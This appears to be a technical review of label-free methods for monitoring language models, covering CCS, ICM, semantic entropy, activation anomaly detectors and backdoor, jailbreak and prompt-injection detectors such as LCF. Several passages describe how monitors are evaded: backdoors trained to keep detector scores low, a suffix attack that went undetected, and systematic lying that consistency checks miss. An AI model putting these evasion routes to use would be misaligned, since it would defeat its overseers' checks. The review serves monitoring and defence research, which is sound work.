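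Most of the experiments used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some with 100% accuracy.

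A more realistic version added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive." CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. CCS may not have detected her opinion itself, because a feature that detects whether the same word appears twice would give the same result.

In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. The prompt showed that she classified texts correctly except those about companies, which she misclassified because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and the rest gave the correct answer. The two groups differed only in their random initialization, and an operator without labels could not tell which kind of probe they had. A probe trained on labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answer.

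The consistency requirement may contribute little to CCS's success. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the two texts in each pair, without requiring consistency, and reached 70.1% accuracy, about one percentage point below CCS. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agree on more questions than two independent methods with those accuracies would. Both methods seem to find whatever differs most between the texts after the effect of "Yes" and "No" is removed. This is the sentiment in a plain set of film reviews, but it becomes Alice's opinion when the prompt includes one.

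Whether a stricter consistency requirement would help depends on how many of the model's features are as consistent as the truth. Burns has argued that there will be few, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

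*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a narrower fix, which is to group the contrast pairs by their activations and normalise each group separately. If the "Banana" texts form one group and the "Shed" texts another, subtracting each group's own average removes much of the difference between them. This only helps with distractions prominent enough to form groups, and groups could also form around truth itself.

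### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) applies a consistency requirement to a whole set of labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a batch of examples and search for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each example's label, given that example and all the other examples with their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled "True", and α sets the balance between the two terms.

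Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The labels False, True, False, True don't contradict each other and follow a single idea, so the model can predict each from the others. The labels True, False, False, True don't contradict each other either, but they mark dishonesty as harmless in one pair and harmful in the other. The reverse of the first set, True, False, True, False, also follows a single idea, but the model assigns it a lower probability because it has learned what "harmless" and "True" mean. ICM can therefore use the model's knowledge of language to determine which end of the axis is true, whereas CCS needed outside information.

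Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight examples labelled at random. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score. It also keeps some that lower it, though less often as the search goes on, so that it can recover from early mistakes. Fine-tuning the model on the finished labels, or putting the labelled examples in its prompt, then lets it judge new cases.

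| Accuracy after fine-tuning | ICM labels | Dataset's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The CCS figures are for a probe without fine-tuning. They are generous because Wen and colleagues report the best layer and whichever end of the probe scores better when read as "true". Each example in the last row's dataset was labeled by only one crowdworker, which may be why ICM did better there.

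ICM fails when the model has no prior idea of the property. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better, and ICM did no better than guessing. An operator who wants to enforce an unusual company rule would face the same problem, though stating the rule in the prompt might help.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that ICM and related methods succeed when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. It also calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised. Nobody supplies answers during the search, but the model has already learned from a great deal of human writing.

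### Tests with distractions, rare cases and unanswerable questions

Most of the datasets in these studies suited the methods because they had equal numbers of true and false examples, clear answers and no feature more prominent than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these advantages and used them to test CCS, PCA and a simpler relative of ICM. In this simpler method, a model labels examples and then uses its own labels as the prompt for another round. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) had introduced it in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* to find out which parts of ICM matter. They found that its labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute to produce.

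Canavan and colleagues tested distractions by adding irrelevant features to solutions of school maths problems. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Most lost less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of tense. Another test used prompts about whether public political statements were factually correct. The labels from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

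Rare cases matter more for monitoring, because most traffic is harmless. If "Yes" were the right answer to every question in the CCS example above, the "Yes" texts would average (5, 1), and subtracting that average would remove truth along with the last word. On the maths problems, CCS and PCA got significantly worse when every solution in the training set was correct. Unexpectedly, they did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong.

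Canavan and colleagues then tested whether the methods could separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method fitted to them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe fitted to labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version. Training on labels from an easy, unrelated task can therefore work better than requiring consistency on the target task, but it doesn't do so reliably.

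The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle of the scale. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them spread the scores for the opinions almost as widely as those for the maths solutions. A high score therefore didn't mean that the question had a correct answer. Combining several probes, or combining CCS with labels from an easy task, helped in only some tests.

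Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and some of their datasets are artificial. An operator without labels may still get worse results than theirs, because they used labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of each probe meant "true". They warn that a method like this could fail without anyone noticing, since people would use it where they have no labels to check it against.

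### Semantic entropy

Consistency across repeated answers can be measured without a probe. If a model has learned an answer, it should give the same one each time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong and arbitrary statements that may change when the same prompt is run again. For example, when asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a cancer drug, a model sometimes answers "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D", which is wrong.

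The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France. A language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, judges whether one answer implies another.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. In the simplest version, p is the group's share of the sampled answers.

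Suppose that six of ten answers name G12C in various words, three name G12D and one names a different protein. Then

SE = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90

using natural logarithms. If all ten answers meant the same, the entropy would be 0, and if all ten differed it would be log 10, or about 2.30. Grouping by meaning is essential. If the ten answers were all worded differently, the entropy of the wordings would be 2.30 even if they all named G12C.

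The score applies to the question more than to any one answer. Here the most common answer is correct, but the entropy is high enough that an operator might still flag that answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, internet searches and arithmetic. They measured how well each method predicted which answers were wrong.

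| Method | Labelled answers needed | Extra answers per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 10 | 0.790 |
| Entropy of the exact wording | None | 10 | 0.691 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, given the alternatives | Up to 20 | 10 | 0.698 |
| Probe on the final activations | 400 | None | 0.687 |

The labelled probe did even worse on kinds of questions missing from its training data, while semantic entropy has no training data to become outdated. But the probe was simple and trained on few examples, so the table doesn't show that semantic entropy beats every labelled probe.

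Deciding which answers mean the same thing can require judgement about the context. Asked when a broadcaster's digital service began, one model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method put these in different groups, so it flagged a correct answer. Longer texts need more preparation, so Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then compared three new answers to each question with the original claim. Semantic entropy ranked the 150 claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each was likely to be true.

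Sampling uses the most compute. Generating ten extra answers multiplies the compute for each reply several times over, and comparing them adds more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates the entropy with Bayesian statistics and needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, but that is still too many for most live traffic.

### Predicting the entropy from a single run

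In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) move the sampling to the training stage. For each training question, the model writes one answer, and they save the model's activations at a single token. They then sample ten more answers, compute their semantic entropy and label the question "high" or "low". They set the boundary between the two labels so that the entropies within each group are as alike as possible. For example, entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9 would split between 0.3 and 1.6. They then fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the saved activations.

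In live use, this probe needs only the activations from the answer the model is already writing. It can also use the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, with slightly lower accuracy. An operator could use that version to send doubtful questions elsewhere.

Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe tracks the model's uncertainty by adding a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with such passages. On a set of biomedical questions, however, the probe may have relied on a shortcut. Many had yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for different meanings, so recognising the question type was enough to predict low entropy.

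On the tasks they were trained on, entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes of the same design trained on labels for whether each answer was correct. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the label-trained probes to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probes, depending on the model and answer length. On a task left out of training, the entropy probes were better in every setting, by 0.022 to 0.105. They did not match full semantic entropy, which takes about ten times as much compute.

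Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the better transfer. Uncertainty is a property of the model, so it may be easier to read from the activations than correctness, which depends on the outside world. Probes trained on correctness labels may also learn clues specific to one dataset, such as whether a question is about a subject the model usually gets right.

For an operator, the source of the labels may matter more than the transfer. When the traffic or the model changes, people have to check which new answers are right before they can retrain a probe on correctness labels. Retraining an entropy probe instead takes a sample of recent questions and enough computing time to answer each of them ten more times. Kossen and colleagues trained on standard question sets without using the correct answers, and they propose unlabelled text as a larger source of training data.

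### Errors the model makes every time

If all ten answers name G12D, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten were right. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that the share of hallucinations for which all the sampled answers had the same meaning ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Since 0 is the lowest possible score, no useful threshold can catch these cases, so recall can't exceed 61% on the ambiguous questions or 1% on the financial summaries.

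The model's token probabilities recover some of the lost signal. Among zero-entropy cases, a measure of token uncertainty was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations scored below the median correct answer.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, inconsistent errors become much rarer, but the number of consistent errors, which semantic entropy can't detect, stays the same or rises. Suppose that in 100 answers a small model makes 20 inconsistent and 10 consistent errors, and a larger one makes 5 inconsistent and 10 consistent errors. The larger model is more accurate, but semantic entropy can't detect two thirds of its errors, compared with a third of the smaller model's. The strong results for semantic entropy in 2024 came from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which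 answered questions without the source passages so that they would make more mistakes.

Entropy probes also miss consistent errors, because their training labels mark every such error as "low". A labelled probe can at least learn from examples of these errors. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues say their method cannot detect several other failures, including systematic mistakes in reasoning and a model misleading its user in pursuit of a reward. An agent that told the same lie in every run would have a semantic entropy of 0. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come when a system "does something bad but is confident and systematic".

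*Too Consistent to Detect* reports that different models often make different consistent errors, so it adds a second model's activations to the probe's input. This made the probe much better at detecting these errors in three model families. Errors that both models share, such as a misconception common in their training data, would remain hard to detect.

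## Detectors of unusual activations

A probe can miss kinds of misbehaviour that its labelled examples left out. An anomaly detector learns only from normal cases, so it could in principle catch misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, but it can also flag unusual inputs that are harmless. In tests on language models, anomaly detectors ranked bad cases above harmless ones fairly well, but at a threshold an operator might use, they missed several times as many bad cases as a probe trained on labelled examples.

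### Scores from a classifier's output

The simplest detectors need only the output of a classifier. The network gives each class c a logit z_c, and the *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z)

The *maximum softmax probability* is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, and an operator flags any input for which it is too low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) traces this baseline to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who found that networks give lower maximum probabilities to pictures from classes absent from their training data. This simple method did much better than GradNorm on small images.

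The *energy score* uses the same logits without turning them into shares:

E = −log Σ exp(z)

A higher energy means a more unusual input. Three invented inputs show how the two scores differ.

| Input | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 4, 3 | 0.99 | −9.0 |
| B | 4, −1, −2 | 0.99 | −4.0 |
| C | 8, 8, 8 | 0.33 | −9.1 |

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it makes A and B look equally normal, although B's logits are all five points lower than A's. The energy score separates A from B, but it makes C look as normal as A, even though C's logits don't clearly favor one class.

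Neither score uses the correct class, but ordinary networks aren't trained to be less confident about novel inputs, as Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) point out in *Outside the Box*, and this weakens both scores. Diers and Pigorsch try to get more information from the probabilities by considering them all together. They fit an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and counts a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. The forest needs only the network's predictions on a validation set. They got better results by training a classifier to distinguish those predictions from predictions on photographs of food, which stood in for unusual images. Nobody has to label the images by hand, because each label records only which collection a picture came from.

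A language model's classes are the words it could write next. Its highest probability may be low just because several words would fit equally well, so the language model detectors described below use activations instead.

### Mahalanobis distance

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a list of activations x lies from the average of the normal examples, μ, taking into account how the activations vary together:

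d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on normal inputs, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ then has 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 off it. For a new input with activations (2, −2), multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives (10, −10). The dot product of that with (2, −2) is 40, and its square root, the Mahalanobis distance, is about 6.3. The same steps give 2.1 for an input at (2, 2). Both inputs are at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the mean, but the first has a larger Mahalanobis distance because its activations have opposite signs, which is unusual for normal inputs.

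In a layer with 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct entries, and estimating them well takes a lot of normal examples. Some detectors therefore ignore the correlations and measure only how many standard deviations each activation is from its mean. These detectors would give both points in the example a score of 2.8.

### Stored patterns and boxes

Engineers who verify safety-critical software often use a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks a running system's behaviour against a specification. A neural network has no written specification of what its neurons should do, so researchers derive one from the training data.

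Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which neurons are on or off in a layer near the output. They work with ReLU neurons, which output either zero or a positive number, so each image produces a string of zeros and ones. After training the network, they run the training images through it again and store, for each class, the strings from images it classified correctly. In use, the monitor compares a new image's string with those stored for the class the network chose, and raises an alarm if none is similar.

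Two patterns count as similar if they differ in at most γ positions. With three neurons and a single stored pattern, 001, a monitor with γ = 1 also accepts 101, 011 and 000. The data structure that stores the patterns can handle only about 200 neurons, so in larger layers the monitor covers only the neurons with the most influence on the chosen class.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, and the last column below is calculated from that error rate.

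| Tolerance γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

With a tolerance of 2, a flagged image is far more likely than a random image to be misclassified, but the monitor misses five in six misclassified images. On stop signs in a set of German traffic signs, the monitor flagged a third of all images at a tolerance of 0 and 4.6% at a tolerance of 3. More than half of the images flagged at a tolerance of 3 were misclassified.

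Cheng and colleagues stress that every alarm is genuine, in the sense that no training image came within the tolerance of the new pattern. This guarantees only that the pattern is new. On the digits, the network had classified the image correctly in about nine tenths of the alarms at a tolerance of 0, and in about two thirds at a tolerance of 2. The monitor needs no labels in use, but Cheng and colleagues used true classes to select the training images and a labelled validation set to choose γ. They also suggest watching for a rise in the number of alarms, which the developers of a self-driving car could use as a sign that road conditions have diverged from the training data.

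An on-off pattern doesn't record how strongly each neuron is active. Henzinger and colleagues keep that information by storing the lowest and highest value that each neuron took for each class. These ranges form a box. In their small example with two neurons, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 in the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. If the network assigns a new input to that class and the neurons' values are 0.02 and 0.35, the monitor accepts the decision. If the values are 0.20 and 0.35, it reports a possible novelty. Checking a box takes two comparisons per neuron, so the monitor adds almost no computation when the network runs.

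A box doesn't capture correlations. If the normal examples in the Mahalanobis calculation included (2, 2) and (−2, −2), one box around them would also contain (2, −2), the point that broke the pattern. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing each class into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster. Every training example also stays inside its box, so a single outlier widens the range for all later inputs.

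*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) combines the two designs by recording which of several intervals each neuron's value falls into. On-off patterns and boxes are special cases of this method. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of the field, the number of positions in which two of these finer patterns differ no longer has a clear physical meaning.

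Boxes are hard to apply to language models. Suppose an operator has 200 normal examples and a layer with 4,096 activations. For any one activation, a new normal input has a 2 in 201 chance of producing a value above or below all 200 examples, so on average it will fall outside the box on about 41 activations even when nothing is wrong. A detector for a language model has to add up many small departures and judge whether the total is unusual.

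### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone hides in a model during training, to be set off later by a trigger in the prompt. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, from researchers at Singapore Management University, presents LCF, a detector for backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. LCF relies on the observation that activations change smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary prompts. An attack has to redirect the model at some layer, which should cause an abnormal change.

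LCF works in four steps.

1. At the last token of the prompt, it scores each layer by how far its change to the activations lies from the average change, in standard deviations.
2. These distances run higher in some layers than in others. LCF therefore subtracts each layer's average distance and divides by the standard deviation of that layer's distances. A model with 32 layers now has a list z of 32 comparable numbers.
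3. It combines them into one score, D = √( (z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄) ), where z̄ is the average list and P the inverse of the covariance matrix. This is the Mahalanobis distance again, applied to a few dozen layers instead of thousands of activations. Two hundred examples are still few for this purpose, so LCF uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariances towards a simpler pattern.
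4. To set the threshold, it leaves out each of the 200 clean examples in turn, refits the third step on the other 199 and scores the one it left out. The threshold is the score that 10% of the examples exceed.

If a prompt scores above the threshold, the user gets a standard refusal before the model writes anything. The calculation changes the model's speed by less than 0.1%.

Combining all the layers matters because different attacks show up at different depths. Jailbreaks tended to cause the largest anomalies in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers, and backdoors mostly in later layers. On Llama-3, however, the best layer for detecting a backdoor was most often in the middle.

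The main test covered 56 backdoors: seven ways of planting them, two hidden behaviours and four models. The table gives averages for each model.

| Model | Attacks missed | Attacks missed, excluded case added | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

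LCF catches almost everything in the first column, but at a 15% false positive rate, about one harmless request in seven gets a refusal. Few developers could accept that in a product, and when attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms would be false.

The false positive rate also exceeds its 10% target for every model. The researchers attribute this to chance variation in a sample of 200, but chance alone should sometimes produce a rate below the target. The excess may come partly from the first step, where the averages and standard deviations still include the example that LCF later leaves out. This would make each calibration example look slightly more normal than a new prompt.

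The researchers excluded one backdoor on Llama-3 and one on Qwen2.5-14B, and LCF missed about 77% of the attacks in each. Both models had begun to show the planted behaviour on clean prompts, so the "normal" examples contained the behaviour the detector was meant to catch. LCF would not warn an operator about this problem, but the operator might notice it in ordinary testing because the model misbehaves without the trigger.

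Results for other attacks varied more. LCF flagged 92 to 100% of jailbreaks that use a well-known role-play template, and 62 to 100% of those that use softer role-play or computer-generated strings of characters. For prompt injections, it flagged every instruction written in ordinary language, but malicious code was harder to detect among programming questions, where code is normal. LCF caught 43% of this code on Llama-3 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. False positive rates in these tests ranged from 13 to 22%. LCF needed separate calibration on emails and on programming questions, because general-purpose examples didn't define "normal" well enough for either.

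LLMScan, a detector that trains on labelled attacks for each model, did better than LCF on the jailbreaks. Its AUROC was higher by 0.16 on Llama-3 and by 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B, but it used 65 to 113 times as much computation per prompt.

An attacker who knows about LCF can train a backdoor to keep its LCF score low. Under light pressure to do so, LCF still caught every attack in the three backdoors tested. Under the heaviest pressure, one backdoor evaded LCF 76.5% of the time, and the other two evaded it less than 17% of the time. A version of LCF that monitored only one layer was much easier to evade.

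### Local sparsity

LCF's tests only partly show what a detector loses without labels. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, from ETH Zürich, shows the loss more clearly by comparing seven label-free detectors with a supervised probe on the same texts and the same six models.

Their own detectors rely on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama-3-8B, it turns 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, and a typical text activates about 66 of them. The researchers expected similar texts to share most of their active features, so a detector would have to track far fewer numbers within a group of similar texts.

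The simpler of their two detectors, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

1. It collects the features of about 165,000 safe texts, at the last token of the model's response.
2. It sorts the texts into 50 to 200 clusters and computes the average of each.
3. It keeps only the features that are active most often across all the texts, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model.
4. It assigns a new text to the cluster with the nearest average and adds up the differences from that average over the features it has kept.

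If the average is (5, 0, 2) on three features and the new text has (9, 0, 1), the score is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. The detector runs on the end of the response, so it can block an answer from reaching the user only after the model has written it.

Within a cluster, safe and unsafe texts activated almost the same features and differed mainly in how strongly they activated them. A monitor that stored only whether each feature was active would therefore detect little difference between the two kinds of text.

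The second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, chooses the features separately for each cluster and, on most of the models, also adjusts the autoencoder to that cluster. It scores a text by how badly the autoencoder, using those features, reconstructs the text's activations. The researchers also tested the plain Mahalanobis distance and a Gaussian mixture, which describes normal activations as several overlapping clouds instead of one.

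The unsafe texts came from three benchmarks that cover requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. The table averages the results over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

| Detector | Unsafe labels in fitting | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.99 | 94% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | No | 0.91 | 62% |
| Gaussian mixture | No | 0.90 | 61% |
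| FreqMask-KM | No | 0.90 | 47% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.89 | 48% |

The label-free detectors' AUROC is 0.08 to 0.10 lower than the probe's. At the 5% threshold, the probe misses 6% of unsafe texts and the label-free detectors miss 38 to 53%. The AUROC gap looks small by comparison because AUROC also counts thresholds that would flag half of all harmless texts. A higher AUROC doesn't reliably mean higher recall, either. FreqMask-KM had a higher AUROC on Llama-3-8B (0.937) than on Ministral-8B (0.914), but lower recall (46% versus 68%). Its worst result among the larger models was on Gemma 4, where it caught 26% of unsafe texts and the probe caught 94%.

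The elaborate methods also did little better than the old ones. FreqMask-KM was no better on average than the Mahalanobis distance, and LearnedMask-LoRA did about as well as the Gaussian mixture. On the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, no label-free detector reached an AUROC of 0.80, while the probe reached 0.98.

### How fair the comparison is

The researchers trained the probe with unsafe labels and present it as an upper limit for the other detectors. They don't say which unsafe examples they trained it on, but the only unsafe texts they list come from the three test benchmarks, so the probe was very probably trained on the same categories it was tested on. If so, the gap in recall shows how much the other detectors lose by not having labels when good labels exist. The probe would probably do worse against a new kind of attack, as Google's probes did on attacks rewritten as stories, and the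 gap could narrow or disappear. The researchers report no test of the probe on a category missing from its training data.

The label-free detectors also relied on labels, because the researchers chose their settings, such as the number of clusters, by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe texts. These settings strongly affect performance. On Qwen3-8B with 100 clusters, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.38 when it kept 50 features and 0.92 when it kept 200. On Ministral-8B, its AUROC was 0.91 with 50 clusters but 0.77 with either 25 or 100. An operator who had only safe texts could not tell a good setting from one that does worse than chance.

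The researchers did not tune the choice of layer. On Gemma 4, FreqMask-KM detected jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.83 at the layer they used, but it would have reached 0.96 at an earlier layer.

### Harmless but unfamiliar text

The safe texts used to fit the detectors included harmless examples from the same benchmarks as the unsafe texts, so the harmless texts in the first test resembled the fitting data. A later test added two harmless collections that were not used for fitting: everyday passages to complete, and conversations in which people ask an assistant for help.

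This was disastrous for FreqMask-KM. In the table, "before" means the detector fitted on safe texts alone. False alarms are the share of unfamiliar harmless texts that the detector flagged when its threshold was set to flag 5% of familiar harmless texts.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after calibration | False alarms before | False alarms after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.27 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.2% |
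| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | 0.99 | 83% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.45 | 0.96 | 62% | 2.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.52 | 0.97 | 73% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.71 | 0.98 | 16% | 1.5% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.97 | 12% | 4.1% |

On three of the six models, the AUROC was worse than chance. If users started making a new kind of ordinary request, the operator would see a similarly large number of alarms.

The "after" columns show the effect of a small number of labels. The researchers labelled 1% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, and used them to correct the scores cluster by cluster:

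g = a_c · s + b_c

where s is the original score and a_c and b_c are two numbers fitted for cluster c. The correction works because the two kinds of text gather in different places. Half of all the unsafe texts fell into between two and nine clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless texts into between one and three. On none of the models did these two groups of clusters overlap.

Suppose the unfamiliar harmless texts mostly fall in one cluster and score 8, and the unsafe texts mostly fall in another and score 5. No single threshold can flag the unsafe texts without also flagging the harmless ones. If the fit sets a to 1 for both clusters, and b to −6 for the first and 0 for the second, the scores become 2 and 5, and a threshold of 3 separates them. Using the same a and b for every cluster would not help, because stretching or shifting all the scores together keeps them in the same order.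 Clusters with too few labelled texts use values fitted to all the labels together.

Calibration raised the AUROC of FreqMask-KM to 0.96–0.99, and LearnedMask-LoRA did slightly better. The supervised probe scored 0.95–0.98 on the same test. Recall at the 5% threshold rose from 0–30% to 68–98%. The starting figures are lower than in the first comparison, probably because this test pools all the unsafe texts instead of averaging over the three benchmarks.

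The pool held about 314,000 unsafe texts, so one per cent comes to roughly 3,100 labelled unsafe examples, plus 540 labelled harmless ones. With that many labels, an operator could fit a probe instead. Checkervarty's probes were trained on between 10 and 590 conversations. Fewer labels also helped FreqMask-KM, which already had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.89 with only about ten unsafe labels.

The labelled texts also came from the same collections as the test texts, so the calibrated detector had seen examples of the "unfamiliar" material before the test. If users later brought a third kind of harmless text, it might fall into clusters that the calibration had not adjusted, and someone would have to label a sample of that text too.

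The researchers advise against replacing supervised detectors with these alone. They also tested a known attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. It succeeded on 49 of 50 requests with Llama-3-8B and on 47 of 50 with Qwen2-1.5B. FreqMask-KM flagged none of them, although the attack was designed only to overcome the model's refusals, not to lower the detector's score.

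## Telling unusual inputs from wrong behaviour

An anomaly detector measures how unusual an input is, but an operator wants to know whether the model is behaving correctly. A model can respond correctly to an unfamiliar input and fail on one similar to its training data.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference between unusual inputs and wrong behaviour in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, using a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs that they brightened by different amounts. The table is for a hypothetical detector that recognises every unfamiliar input.

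| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photo of a cat, classified as a cat. No alarm, and none needed. | An ordinary photo of a frog, misclassified. No alarm, so the error gets through. |
| Unfamiliar input | A heavily brightened photo of a cat, still classified as a cat. False alarm. | A heavily brightened photo of a ship, classified as a plane. Useful alarm. |

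Even this ideal detector is wrong in two of the four cells. The same problem arises with language models, which might correctly answer a question in an unfamiliar format or repeat a common misconception in reply to an ordinary question. The false alarms that harmless but unfamiliar text caused in the local-sparsity tests belong in the bottom left cell.

### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

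Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its *scope*:

scope of f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor would flag every input outside the scope and nothing else. Because the definition contains the correct answer, researchers can apply it only to labelled data.

The scope is also better defined than the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For example, raising the brightness to level 2 lowers the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, but it isn't clear whether a picture brightened this much should count as unfamiliar.

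Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They could simulate this detector because they knew which collection each image came from. They ran 54 tests, using three collections as familiar data, nine unfamiliar sets for each, and two networks. Some unfamiliar sets showed objects from new classes, while others contained images that had been brightened, blurred, pixelated or altered to fool the network.

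New classes are the most favourable case for such a detector, because the network can only answer with classes it already knows and is therefore always wrong about new ones. Even so, the detector's median recall for the network's errors was below 93%, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. Recall was lower for altered images, and many of the alarms were for images the network had classified correctly.

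How much a perfect detector misses depends on the traffic. The classifier correctly classifies 93.7% of ordinary images and 55.2% of images at brightness level 3. The table applies these rates to three invented streams of 10,000 images.

| Traffic | Errors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half ordinary, half from new classes | 5,315 | 94% | 100% |
| Half ordinary, half brightened | 2,555 | 88% | 45% |
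| 99% ordinary, 1% from new classes | 724 | 14% | 100% |

The last row is closest to normal use. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most errors occur on familiar ones, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses all of those.

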